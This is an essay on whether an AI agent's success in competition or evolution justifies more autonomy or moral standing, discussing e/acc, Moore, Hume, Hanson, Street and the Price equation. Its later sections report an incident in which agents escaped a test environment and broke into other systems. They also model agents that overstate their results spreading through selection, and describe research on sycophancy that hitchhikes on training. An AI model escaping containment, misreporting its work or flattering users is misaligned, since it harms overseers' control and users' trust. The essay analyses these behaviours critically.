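A reader illustrates the objection well in a comment underneath the notes. In the example, a doctor tells a woman with cancer that he could treat her, but that it is the will of the universe for her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but he hasn't given her a reason to refuse treatment.

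The second law of thermodynamics also gives no reason to prefer one option over another because, like nature in Mill's wide sense, it covers them all. Total entropy doesn't fall in an isolated system, whether a company keeps its clerk or sacks him. Verdon could reply that he is talking about probability, and that some futures are more likely than others. But if the odds are as lopsided as he thinks, his advocacy makes little difference. If it does make a difference, people can still choose against those futures and are entitled to ask why they shouldn't.

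Verdon's answer is that physics also supplies the standard of goodness. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he described e/acc as a framework for working out "what is good, what is moral" from first principles. When people ask him about suffering, he replies that it isn't "even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. He considers pain a rough signal that a creature is less likely to persist, and would rather measure persistence directly, by the free energy that a civilisation captures.

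This comes closer to what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy than anything Spencer wrote. Two civilisations might each capture half the output of their star, with the inhabitants free and mostly content in one and enslaved in the other. By Verdon's measure the two are equally good, and if the slaves work longer hours, theirs may be better. He could accept this, but he'd be asking people to give up a judgement they are very sure of for a quantity that is easier to measure. Measuring energy objectively doesn't show that energy is what makes a civilisation good. He compares his critics to the people who attacked Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe, but Galileo had observations against the old astronomy, and no observation could show that the slaves' civilisation is as good as the other.

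### A better argument for competition

The notes also contain an argument that doesn't depend on claims about the universe, namely that markets with many varied competitors are better than central planners at discovering what is useful. Planners have incomplete information, because a lot is lost on the way up a hierarchy. They rely on models simple enough for people to understand, but society is more complex than those models. They tend to suppress variety to make their own job easier, which leaves everyone less able to adapt when conditions change (the notes cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher in support). A central authority is also fragile, because anyone who corrupts the few people at the top controls everything below them.

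In the Hsu interview, Verdon put this in computer science terms. A system can exploit what already works or explore for something better, and a free market explores with "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". He also said that central control attracts people who want power, including those who take over organisations that well-meaning people founded.

These are ordinary claims about consequences. Economists and historians can test them against cases, and nobody has to believe that capitalism is a mind. The claims assume a goal most people share, which is that people get useful things. Moore allowed that evolution could help in this way, by showing what is attainable and how, once we have settled what we want.

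The claims are probably true of many things, such as restaurants and phone apps, but they are weaker where a failure hurts people who had no part in the experiment. Hsu raised this worry with Verdon on behalf of Verdon's opponents, who he said would accept as much variety as possible so long as someone limits the risk of disaster. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the unpredictable extremes that bring disasters also bring the great innovations.

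That's true of only some controls. A ban on all payment agents would prevent the best results along with the worst. A rule that no agent may send more than £5,000 to a new bank account without a person's approval would prevent a large fraud and still let Agent 7 find every early-payment discount in the ledger. Much of the skill in regulating is finding limits like the second one, and Verdon is right that regulators often fail to.

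Even if the argument succeeds completely, it supports an arrangement in which many people choose among many systems. It doesn't directly support leaving any of those systems unsupervised, and it may count against doing so. Competition finds useful products because buyers drop the ones that don't work, and buyers can only do that if someone notices the faults. If a thousand companies each choose a payments agent and supervise it, any of them might spot a fault. If they all adopt last year's winner and stop supervising it, they recreate the fragility that Verdon fears in central government, because a forger who gets past the agent at one company can get past it at all of them.

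A defender could answer that thousands of different agents, acting freely, would explore far more possibilities than people could. They no doubt would, but the results would serve people only if people could still reject the agents that served them badly. The argument does support letting companies experiment with autonomy, particularly when a company would bear its own losses. It therefore supports the finance manager's freedom to try this, but not the conclusion that Agent 7 will do well.

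Late in the 2026 interview, Verdon said that he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that those at the top should exert little control because little information reaches them, and he offered the American central bank as a model because it makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that there might be some regulation of AI, but he thinks no current proposal has the right scope and that no regulation is best for now. He also said he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing one to counterbalance it. In 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants acceleration with more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, according to the episode notes for the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik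 Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

On the larger claims he hasn't moved. He still calls progress inevitable, and still says that people must "accelerate or die".

### The same forecast with the opposite advice

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) to several people who welcome a takeover by AI. Many of them, he wrote, "seem to be conflating evolution with progress and goodness", as if we should welcome whatever evolution tends towards. His examples are Google co-founder Larry Page, the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sutton. The account of Page's views comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page debate Elon Musk and described his position as the belief that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

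The charge fits some of them better than others. Tegmark's summary of Page's view puts "natural" next to "desirable" without connecting them, but someone else's summary is weak evidence of how Page reasons. Schmidhuber argued that it's all right for humans not to remain the crown of creation because there is beauty and grandeur in being a tiny part of a universe that is growing more complex. This is a value judgement, so he hasn't skipped the step that Spencer skipped, though the beauty might not console the people who were replaced. The charge fits Sutton's abstract but mostly doesn't fit his interview.

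Hendrycks agrees with much of the forecast. He too expects competition to push companies and governments into handing decisions to AI, and thinks that intelligence brings power. He explains this through selection, which he expects to favour selfish systems. Yet he concludes that people should counteract these forces. Sutton and Hendrycks share a prediction but give opposite advice, so the prediction alone can't show whose advice is right. They disagree about what the successors would be like and how much it matters if people lose control.

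Hendrycks supports his advice by pointing out that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them when food is plentiful, and a tendency to favour their own kin that feeds racism. He argues that evolution would be bad for AI systems too. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins in arms races that cause suffering and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. AI systems could get stuck in similar conflicts, so even someone who cares only about our AI successors has a reason to restrain the process that produces them.

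He also argues that even people who dream of settling the galaxies would lose little by waiting. He estimates that slowing down would lose them at worst a few galaxies a year, while rushing could lose them everything. To use invented numbers, if there are a billion galaxies to settle and each year of delay loses ten, then a ten-year delay loses 100 galaxies, or one ten-millionth of the total. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one in ten million.

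The calculation is right, but it leaves out two things that Verdon cares about. People who are ill now may die waiting for treatments that AI could have found, and the galaxies would not help them. The more serious omission is Verdon's fear that any body strong enough to slow AI down everywhere would become a permanent tyranny with the only powerful AI. Even a one per cent chance of that would make the expected loss from a delay far greater than 100 galaxies. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can slow AI development without building such a body, which is a question about institutions that we can't answer from evolution or thermodynamics.

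### If it's going to happen anyway

Inevitability doesn't make an outcome good. At most, it excuses people from trying to prevent the outcome, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A duty to help bring it about requires another premise, and the obvious candidates, such as "people should help along whatever they can't stop", would also imply that people should help spread the common cold.

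Some critics explain the appeal of inevitability psychologically. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to ideas that relieve the pain by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Verdon similarly thinks his opponents can't bear uncertainty and want control to relieve their anxiety. Both theories may be right about some people. But readers should probably be wary if they enjoy either one, since neither is evidence about whether succession will happen or would be good.

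A more practical weakness is that "inevitable" usually means "sooner or later, in some form". People who live beside a river know it will flood one day, so they build embankments and don't put the hospital on the lowest ground. Similarly, even if AI systems were certain to hold great power by the end of the century, it could still be entirely open which systems would hold it, with what goals, on what terms and with what means of taking it back. Sutton himself wants to shape these things. In Singapore he said that we should change the world AI systems live in so that they cooperate naturally, which would require people to act.

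Verdon is less consistent about it. He told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". Later in the same interview he said that the world is far more steerable than people think, that he had set out to steer American AI policy, and that without such efforts "we would have pretty bad outcomes". He evidently believes that his opponents could win, or he wouldn't campaign this hard. He probably means that progress will resume eventually, in some country or after some collapse. That may be true, but the delay could last a century, which would matter a great deal to people alive now.

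Inevitability helps least in justifying a single decision. Even if it were certain that almost every company will let agents pay invoices without approval by 2035, a finance manager would still have to decide whether to do it this year, with an agent that nobody has tested on forged invoices. The agents may be better by 2035, or companies may have learned what to check.

### What rivals will do

The remaining defence is that if we don't give AI agents more autonomy, our rivals will. This argument is about protecting our own interests, and it doesn't claim that the outcome is good or that the winning system deserves anything. It can be a good argument, but how good depends on what our rivals will do and what would change their minds.

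Suppose our company competes with another, and each decides whether to keep human checks on its payments agent. The invented numbers below show how well our company does in each case.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| We keep our checks | 3 | 0 |
| We drop our checks | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gains one point by dropping its checks. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their checks and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the situation of the leading AI companies.

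Small changes to the numbers change the advice. If a regulator or an insurer charges two points to any company that drops its checks, the bottom row becomes 2 and −1, and we do better to keep ours whatever the rival does. If instead unsupervised agents make expensive mistakes, and a company that drops its checks alone gets 2 rather than 4, our best policy is to do what the rival does. "They'll do it anyway" is then a decisive reason to drop our checks, but only if it's true. A company that convinces itself its rivals will drop their checks can start the race it feared by dropping its own.

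The argument also has limits even where it works. It justifies doing only what is needed to keep up, so a company that must match its rivals' speed may still be able to keep a cap on payments. It depends on the rivals making money from their decision, and they may be about to lose that money to a forger. And it applies equally to good and bad agents, so it can't show that Agent 7 is fit for the job.

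### Can anyone change the terms?

Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether AI competitors can change the terms on which they compete. In late July, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would do much of the work of developing their successors. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As The Decoder points out, they asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause.

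The signatories included senior leaders such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

This is fairly good evidence against the version of the rivals argument in which everyone else is determined to race whatever happens. Many people inside the rival companies say they would like the option of slowing down if the others did too. It is weak evidence that the terms can be changed, because signing a letter requires little sacrifice and the signatories say the necessary tools don't exist. A company that is ahead may also have commercial reasons to support a common speed limit.

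What people have done is stronger evidence than what they have signed. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its own model training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems. So a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors, at least after a serious incident. State legislatures have also passed laws on the safety of advanced AI. A law of this kind places the same duty on every company it covers, much as the regulator's charge does in the example. But the politicians behind three of these laws evidently didn't think the laws were enough. In a letter that the New York State Assembly put online in September, they urged the companies to work together on pacing and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

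A slowdown faces large obstacles. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. When Amodei called in September for companies to slow down, Altman and Musk echoed him, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would lose the American edge over China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in China's state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw both positions as ways of containing China. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argued the same week that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

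Verdon goes further and predicts that if the United States and China did agree to a pause, they would secretly break it, because there is "too much upside". He may be right, although how easily they could cheat depends on how well each could inspect the other, which better tools might improve. Peter Salib is less fatalistic in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), arguing that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. If Salib is right, whether China "will do it anyway" depends partly on the terms of the deal, and the Americans who say it will have some influence over those terms.

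An agreement between two superpowers is about the hardest kind to reach. Companies that compete over invoice software can change the terms of their competition much more easily. If the two or three insurers that cover most of them refused to pay for frauds committed through unsupervised agents, keeping a clerk would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage by the next renewal date.

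## Can an added moral premise repair the argument?

Fear of its rivals might give a company a reason to drop the clerk, but that reason would be just as strong if the company had picked its agent at random. For Agent 7's victory to support giving it payment rights, the finance manager needs a bridge premise. It is easy to find one that makes the argument valid, but harder to find one that is true. "Companies should give payment rights to whatever wins their trials" makes the argument valid, but so does an arbitrary premise like "Companies should give payment rights to whatever wins a trial on a Tuesday", if the trial was on a Tuesday.

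### If "better" means "fitter"

The quickest way to repair the argument is to define "better" as "fitter", meaning more successful at spreading. An agent that has driven out its rivals is then better by definition.

Moore's open question argument counts against this definition. If the definition were right, "Is the fitter agent better?" would be as trivial as "Is the fitter agent fitter?" But someone who understands both words can still wonder whether Agent 4, which spread furthest through the company, is better than Agent 2. Moore concluded that goodness and fitness are different properties, and he thought the same argument would defeat any other definition of "good".

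Pigden's *Naturalism* describes a companion argument. Calling something good usually suggests an extra reason to promote it. But if "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasant, which gives nobody a reason to act.

Frankena charged that Moore assumed what he needed to prove. In the Psychology Wiki's summary, Moore takes it as a premise that the question is open, but anyone who accepts the definition will say that it is closed. Calling the definition a fallacy makes this worse, because it treats the definition as a mistake before anyone has shown that it is false. According to Sinclair's *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* (2019), Moore himself later described his account as "a mass of confusions", though he still thought it had a true and important core.

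A question can seem open even when the definition is correct. Pigden points out that people don't fully understand the rules their concepts follow. A child who uses the word "circle" correctly may still wonder whether every point on a circle is equally far from the centre.

Later naturalists who compare goodness with water found a larger gap in Moore's argument. Two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. If "good" and some scientific term name one property, we would have to discover this through research, as chemists did for water, rather than by reflecting on meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* therefore separates the claim that moral facts are natural facts from the claim that moral and scientific sentences are synonymous. Moore's test bears directly only on the second claim.

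These replies succeed against Moore's attempt to refute every form of naturalism at once, but they do little to support defining "better" as "fitter". The child's doubt about circles disappears when someone draws one with a compass, but no explanation of fitness makes it odd to say that Agent 4 spread furthest but Agent 2 is better. The comparison with water doesn't help either. An identity can't have exceptions, so one glass of pure water that wasn't H2O would refute the claim that water is H2O. Chemists could also investigate water only because they could already recognise it, in rain and rivers. Anyone who hopes to discover that goodness is fitness must likewise first be able to recognise good things, and few people who can do that would rank tapeworms highly, however fit they are.

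In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, Arthur Prior (1949) identified a use that the open question argument still has. It works against people who announce as an important truth that only what promotes survival is good and, when asked how they know, reply that this is what "good" means. If so, Prior observed, they have announced that only what promotes survival promotes survival. A naturalist willing to admit this can escape the objection by giving up the claim to have discovered anything about goodness. Prior suggested that such a person might rename the subject "Biological Strategy".

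The manager faces the same choice. If the manager redefines "better" as "higher-scoring", Agent 7 is certainly better, but "We should use the better agent" loses the ordinary meaning that made it sound like common sense. Verdon's proposal to measure the goodness of a civilisation by the energy it captures has the same problem, since people who agreed that we should make civilisation better hadn't agreed that we should make it capture more energy. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential modern defences of Moore appeal to the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. People use "better" partly to settle what to do, which they can't do with a word that means only "more widespread".

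Some people who say that "better" means "more evolved" may be misstating their view. A passage in the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish lecture series, suggests that they may think they have found a quality that rightness always depends on. They would then need to defend this as a moral claim rather than a definition.

### Prior's trick with "or"

A more ambitious defender could deny that the argument needs a bridge at all. In 1960 Prior constructed some examples that seem to cross Hume's gap by logic alone. His own concerned tea-drinking in England and the shooting of New Zealanders, but they work equally well with invoices. Here is an argument from victory:

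1. Agent 7 won the trial.
2. So either Agent 7 won the trial, or the company should let it pay without approval.

And here is an argument from defeat:

1. Agent 7 did not win the trial.
2. Either Agent 7 won the trial, or the company should let it pay without approval.
3. So the company should let it pay without approval.

Both arguments are valid, because an either-or sentence is true if one half is true, and when a true either-or sentence has one false half, the other half must be true. If the either-or sentence is a moral claim, the argument from victory reaches a moral conclusion from a plain fact. If it isn't, the argument from defeat reaches a moral conclusion from two premises that aren't moral. Either way, Hume's principle as people usually state it has an exception.

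This does little to help the manager, because the argument for payment rights works only if Agent 7 lost. Someone who believes the either-or sentence only because Agent 7 won would also have to stop believing it on learning that Agent 7 had lost.

Pigden replies that the validity of the argument from victory doesn't depend on the moral half of its conclusion. We could replace that half with "Agent 7 is a hedgehog" and the argument would still be valid. He proves a revised principle that if a non-logical word appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises, the argument's validity doesn't depend on that word. This applies to "hedgehog" as much as to "ought". It also applies to definitions, which Pigden counts as extra premises. But his proof depends on treating "ought" as a non-logical word, and some logicians treat it as part of logic, like "not" or "all".

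Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* avoids that dispute by testing whole sentences. Russell considers a set of possible situations, one of them actual, and marks some as "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb situation. She then keeps all the facts fixed and changes only which situations count as superb. A sentence is normative if such a change could turn it from true to false. "The company should let Agent 7 pay without approval" is therefore normative, while "Agent 7 won the trial" isn't, because it stays true whichever situations count as superb.

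Russell proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every change of ideals. Suppose instead that the premises are true and some change of ideals would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true after the change. The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid.

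Prior's argument from victory falls under the "unless" exception. Once Agent 7 has won, the sentence "either Agent 7 won or the company should hand over the rights" is true, and no change of ideals can make it false. In the argument from defeat, the premises taken together are already normative. If Agent 7 lost, the either-or sentence is true only if the company should hand over the rights, so a change of ideals can make it false. The exception doesn't cover the manager's original argument, because a person with different ideals could accept every fact about the trial and still reject the proposal.

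Some arguments from facts to moral conclusions do work. If "ought" implies "can", and a clerk cannot possibly check every payment, then it isn't true that the clerk ought to. The premise that full checking is impossible is usually false, though a busy company may be tempted to rely on it. Clerks could usually check every payment if the company hired more of them or made fewer payments.

Another exception concerns necessity, but it doesn't help people who think the rise of AI is inevitable. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argued that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This holds trivially in Russell's models, because whatever happens in every possible situation happens in all the superb ones. It also happens in all the dreadful ones, so this kind of "ought" can't recommend anything.

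Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that she proves results similar to the gap between "is" and "ought" for other subjects. Premises about the past don't entail substantive conclusions about the future, and premises about particular cases don't entail general ones. Nobody infers from this that there are no facts about the future, and the gap between "is" and "ought" gives no better reason to deny that there are moral facts. The company has to cross the gap between past and future anyway, whenever it uses results on old invoices to predict what Agent 7 will do with new ones.

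A defender could say that winning is part of the evidence for such predictions. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014) argue that Hume's and Moore's objections apply to deductive inferences but not to defeasible ones, which new information can overturn. "Agent 7 won, so it will probably do the job well" is defeasible and may be reasonable. But the defender still has to say what doing the job well involves and why winning this trial is evidence of it.

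### Hanson's argument from what lasts

The economist Robin Hanson tries to get from facts about natural selection to advice by starting from what people already want. *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, is addressed to anyone who wants to promote something, X, long after their death. Such a person has to promote some Y now that either lasts or leads to some Z that lasts, and Y or Z must tend to promote X later. He argues that people can use natural selection as a guide to promoting their X, since it is our main account of what lasts and what that leads to.

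For example, a founder might want the company to be paying small suppliers on time fifty years from now. The founder could put prompt payment into every contract (Y), which might shape the habits of later managers (Z). A sensible founder would ask whether those habits could survive a recession or a takeover.

This is good practical reasoning, and it doesn't derive a value from facts alone, because X supplies the goal. Moore allowed evolution the same limited role. Hanson concedes that he is technically using selection only as a means, but adds that it will affect people's strategies so much that "evolving well will seem a lot like an ultimate end".

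He may be right about how it will seem, but people who mistake a means for an end can fail to achieve the end. A charity founded to house the homeless might survive for a century by turning into a firm that organises gala dinners, which would be an evolutionary success even though it no longer housed anyone. The founders should care about the chance that the charity lasts multiplied by the chance that, if it lasts, it still houses people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruthless charity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 10 per cent chance of still housing people if it does, while a scrupulous one has chances of 40 and 60 per cent. The ruthless charity then has a 9 per cent chance of housing people a century from now, compared with 24 per cent for the scrupulous one.

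Hanson's argument also does not favour whichever AI agent is winning. He says the people most likely to promote your X in the future are people like you, so a common way to promote X is to help more people like you evolve. A buyer who cares about honest dealing and applies this advice to agents would help the honest ones spread, which might mean holding back the market leader.

Hanson admits he can't guarantee that his approach will never recommend war, racism or genocide. He thinks it doesn't obviously do so, because such acts invite retaliation and their targets might make better allies. He also says a culture can benefit from sticking to its principles. But these reasons are strategic, and at least the first two no longer apply when the victims have no power to retaliate and nothing to offer as allies. Anyone who thinks genocide is wrong in that case too must already have included that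 judgment in X.

Hanson also answers the charge of a naturalistic fallacy, saying that it is no more a criticism of his view than of any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. A reply in the Overcoming Bias comments, apparently his, argues that if Moore's argument works against "morality is C", it works for any C. It adds that few people who want to use "the greatest good for the greatest number" need to claim that it is true by definition, and that few social Darwinists need such a claim either.

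Hanson is right that the open question argument doesn't single out Darwinians. Both they and the utilitarians can escape it by treating their principles as moral claims rather than definitions, but then they have to defend those claims. One commenter compares Hanson to someone who wants to raise interest rates to reduce inflation, hears that lower inflation would do harm, and replies that critics could say the same about any policy. The reply may be true, but it doesn't show that the policy is good.

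Everyone who draws a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, but some premises are much more plausible than others. It is hard to deny that we have some reason to relieve suffering. The claim that we have some reason to help whatever is spreading is much less plausible, because it implies that doctors have some reason to help influenza. Hanson's own argument doesn't require this second premise, but the argument from competitive success requires something close to it.

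### Does selection find out what is right?

Competitive success might instead be a sign of goodness, without being what makes anything good. It would then be a criterion in Moore's sense. A commenter on Hanson's post claims that fitness is evidence of good morality, "just as it is evidence of good physics".

In physics, there is reason to expect a link between a belief's success and its truth, because engineers who use a false theory of loads build bridges that fall down, and other engineers stop copying them. But a moral belief can be profitable whether or not it is true. A planter who believes that slavery is just will make more money than a neighbour who frees his slaves, and can afford to send more sons to university, where they can spread the belief.

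The philosopher Sharon Street developed an argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Philosophers call it a debunking argument, because it explains why people hold a belief in a way that undermines their grounds for holding it. Street argues against realists, who think some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Selection helps explain, for instance, why nearly everyone thinks they have reason to look after their children.

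Realists must then explain how selection relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have pushed us towards true beliefs. If realists say that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which explains the feeling whether or not it was correct.

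Training an agent can produce the same kind of result. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for improving cash flow, and it ends up treating late payment of small suppliers as acceptable. The reward explains this whether or not paying late is wrong. A developer could reward fair dealing instead, but success would then indicate fairness only as far as the people who designed the scoring could already recognise it.

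Street holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, not that nothing is good. David Enoch, one of the realists who have answered her, argues that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection will have pushed us roughly towards the truth by leading us to value survival. He has to start by assuming a moral truth, which may be fair. But even if survival is somewhat good, it doesn't follow that people should give more power to whatever survives.

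A defender of competition could also use Street's argument against critics of competition, because their belief that Agent 2 is better than Agent 4 has an evolutionary history too. But if an evolutionary history discredits every moral belief, it also discredits the belief that we should trust what selection favours.

### Do winners deserve their gains?

People often feel that winners have earned what they get. This feeling is strongest when a person has succeeded through effort. An inventor who spends ten years on a better pump seems to deserve some of the profits, even if someone else would eventually have invented it.

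To claim desert is to say that someone deserves something because of what they are or have done, and winning may not be the right kind of reason. A runner who wins after the favourite trips is entitled to the medal under the rules, though spectators may say that the favourite deserved it. The company's trial was a way of choosing software, with no rules about a prize and no promise that the winner would get a bank login.

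It is also doubtful that Agent 7 can deserve anything. We usually give credit to people who could have done otherwise, and reward them with things that make their lives better. Agent 7 sacrificed nothing to prepare for the trial, and there is no evidence that it would benefit from moving money without a clerk's approval. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has welfare. If some do, they may deserve decent treatment, but winning the trial would not give Agent 7 a stronger claim to it than the nine agents that lost.

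The engineers who built Agent 7 have a better claim to deserve something, as perhaps do the investors who own it and the people whose work supplied its training data. They might deserve money or recognition, and the company can give them both by buying a licence and thanking them. It doesn't have to let the agent make payments unsupervised, because payment rights aren't a reward. They exist so that suppliers are paid correctly, and other people bear the loss if something goes wrong. A surgeon who deserves a medal has no claim to operate on anyone because of it. Her skill may be a good reason to choose her, but that is an argument about ability rather than desert.

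### Bad arguments on the other side

If all of these added premises fail, the company still doesn't know whether to keep its clerk. Many Victorian reformers wanted to clear sewage out of cities because they thought its smell caused cholera. They were wrong about the smell, but the sewers saved many lives. The manager could likewise be right about Agent 7 for a bad reason, so a colleague who refutes the argument and then declares that the clerk must stay is also drawing an unsupported conclusion.

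People make a similar mistake when they argue that we should restrict an agent because it is artificial. To complete the argument, they would have to add the premise that we should restrict everything artificial. But a pacemaker is artificial, and patients want one because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval. There are also natural agents we should restrict, such as an employee who embezzles.

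A critic of Agent 7 can make a better argument. Philosophy Now's *Darwin Meets Socrates* explains that Hume's principle allows facts to inform a moral conclusion when they are combined with a moral premise. One such premise is that the company shouldn't take needless risks with other people's money. The relevant facts might be that a forger who fools Agent 7 once can quickly fool it a thousand times, and that the bank can't recover the payments. If those facts are true, they are a reason to limit what Agent 7 can pay, and they would be an equally good reason if Agent 7 had come last in the trial.

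## What does selection favour when people design the contest?

When a company keeps the agents that score best, it also keeps whatever else those agents do. The finance manager picked Agent 7 for its correct invoices per hour, and nobody has looked at its other habits. If the company copies Agent 7 into every department, those habits will spread too. Biologists have an equation for this that applies to anything people or nature copy at different rates, and researchers have recently used it to study how AI models change during training.

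### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. It gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a member of the population has, z̄ is the population's average z, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. A member's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. It equals the average of wz over the members, minus w̄z̄. Δz is the average z of a member's copies minus the member's own z, and E[wΔz] is the average of wΔz over the members.

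The first term, which biologists call selection, is the change that comes from some members leaving more copies than others. The second, which they call transmission, is the change that comes from copies differing from their originals.

Suppose a developer has four versions of an agent and makes more copies of the ones that solve more test tasks. Two of the versions overstate their results to users.

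| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 | Overstates results? | Trait, z | Copies, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| B | 78 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| C | 60 | No | 0 | 1 |
| D | 57 | No | 0 | 1 |

Half the versions overstate, so z̄ is 0.5, and the average number of copies, w̄, is 2. The average of w times z is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4, or 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives 0.25. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and the share that overstates rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. Counting the new generation gives the same answer, since six of the eight copies overstate.

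Overstating did not help a version win copies in this contest, because the developer counted only solved tasks. An honest version that solved 80 would also have got three copies. If A and C had overstated instead, the covariance would have been zero and the share would have stayed at 50 per cent.

The developer can use transmission to undo the damage, but only after somebody notices the overstating. If retraining corrects two of the six copies that overstate, Δz is −1/3 for A and for B, the transmission term is −0.25, and the share returns to 50 per cent.

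The equation would give the same 25 points if overstating had caused the wins, for instance because the developer scored the agents on their own reports. If overstating merely accompanied the wins, the developer can train it away without losing any solved tasks, but if it caused them, honest versions will score worse and every new round of the contest will favour the dishonest ones again. The covariance can't show which is true, so the developer has to change the trait on its own and see whether the score changes.

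### Fisher's theorem

The e/acc notes support variety by citing Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which can look like a proof that selection brings improvement. The theorem is roughly the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Replacing z with w turns the covariance into the variance of fitness, so selection raises average fitness by Var(w)/w̄. In the developer's contest the variance is 1 and w̄ is 2, so average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5 copies if each copy goes on to leave as many copies as its original did. A variance can't be negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness, and it raises it faster when the population is more varied.

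But fitness here is only a count of copies. The theorem shows that whatever is good at getting copied becomes more common. In the developer's contest, average fitness rises while honesty falls. Inferring that the population has got better still requires the moral premise that Spencer left out.

The theorem also has restrictive assumptions. Fisher counted only the variance from genes whose effects add up, and only the change that selection causes directly while the environment stays the same. Success usually changes the environment. If a market has room for only four agents, each version leaves an average of one successor per round. Average fitness stays at 1 however fierce the competition is, because each version's rivals are improving too.

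The fittest type does not always become the most common one. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, gives a case with two types, where 99 per cent of offspring belong to the second type whatever their parent was. The second type then makes up 99 per cent of the population even if members of the first leave more offspring. Similarly, if a developer retrained every new copy in the same house style, that style could spread through all the agents no matter which of them won.

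### Hitchhikers in training

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, and training raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, therefore treated question-answer pairs as the population. A pair's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. These ratios average exactly 1, so w̄ drops out of the equation. The transmission term also drops out for traits visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model gives it. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training still spreads or suppresses it.

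The Price equation follows from its definitions by algebra, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues could still test whether estimates from a limited sample of answers would match the changes they measured separately.

The first experiment resembled the developer's contest on a larger scale. A simulated learner chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 questions. An answer's chance of earning reward depended only on its hidden quality, but some answers also carried a marker that had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 training steps, the marker spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

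Next they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about what another person had suggested, and the model earned reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the hint. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each. They did every run three times. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they gave the model two different wrong hints for each of 512 fixed questions and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer.

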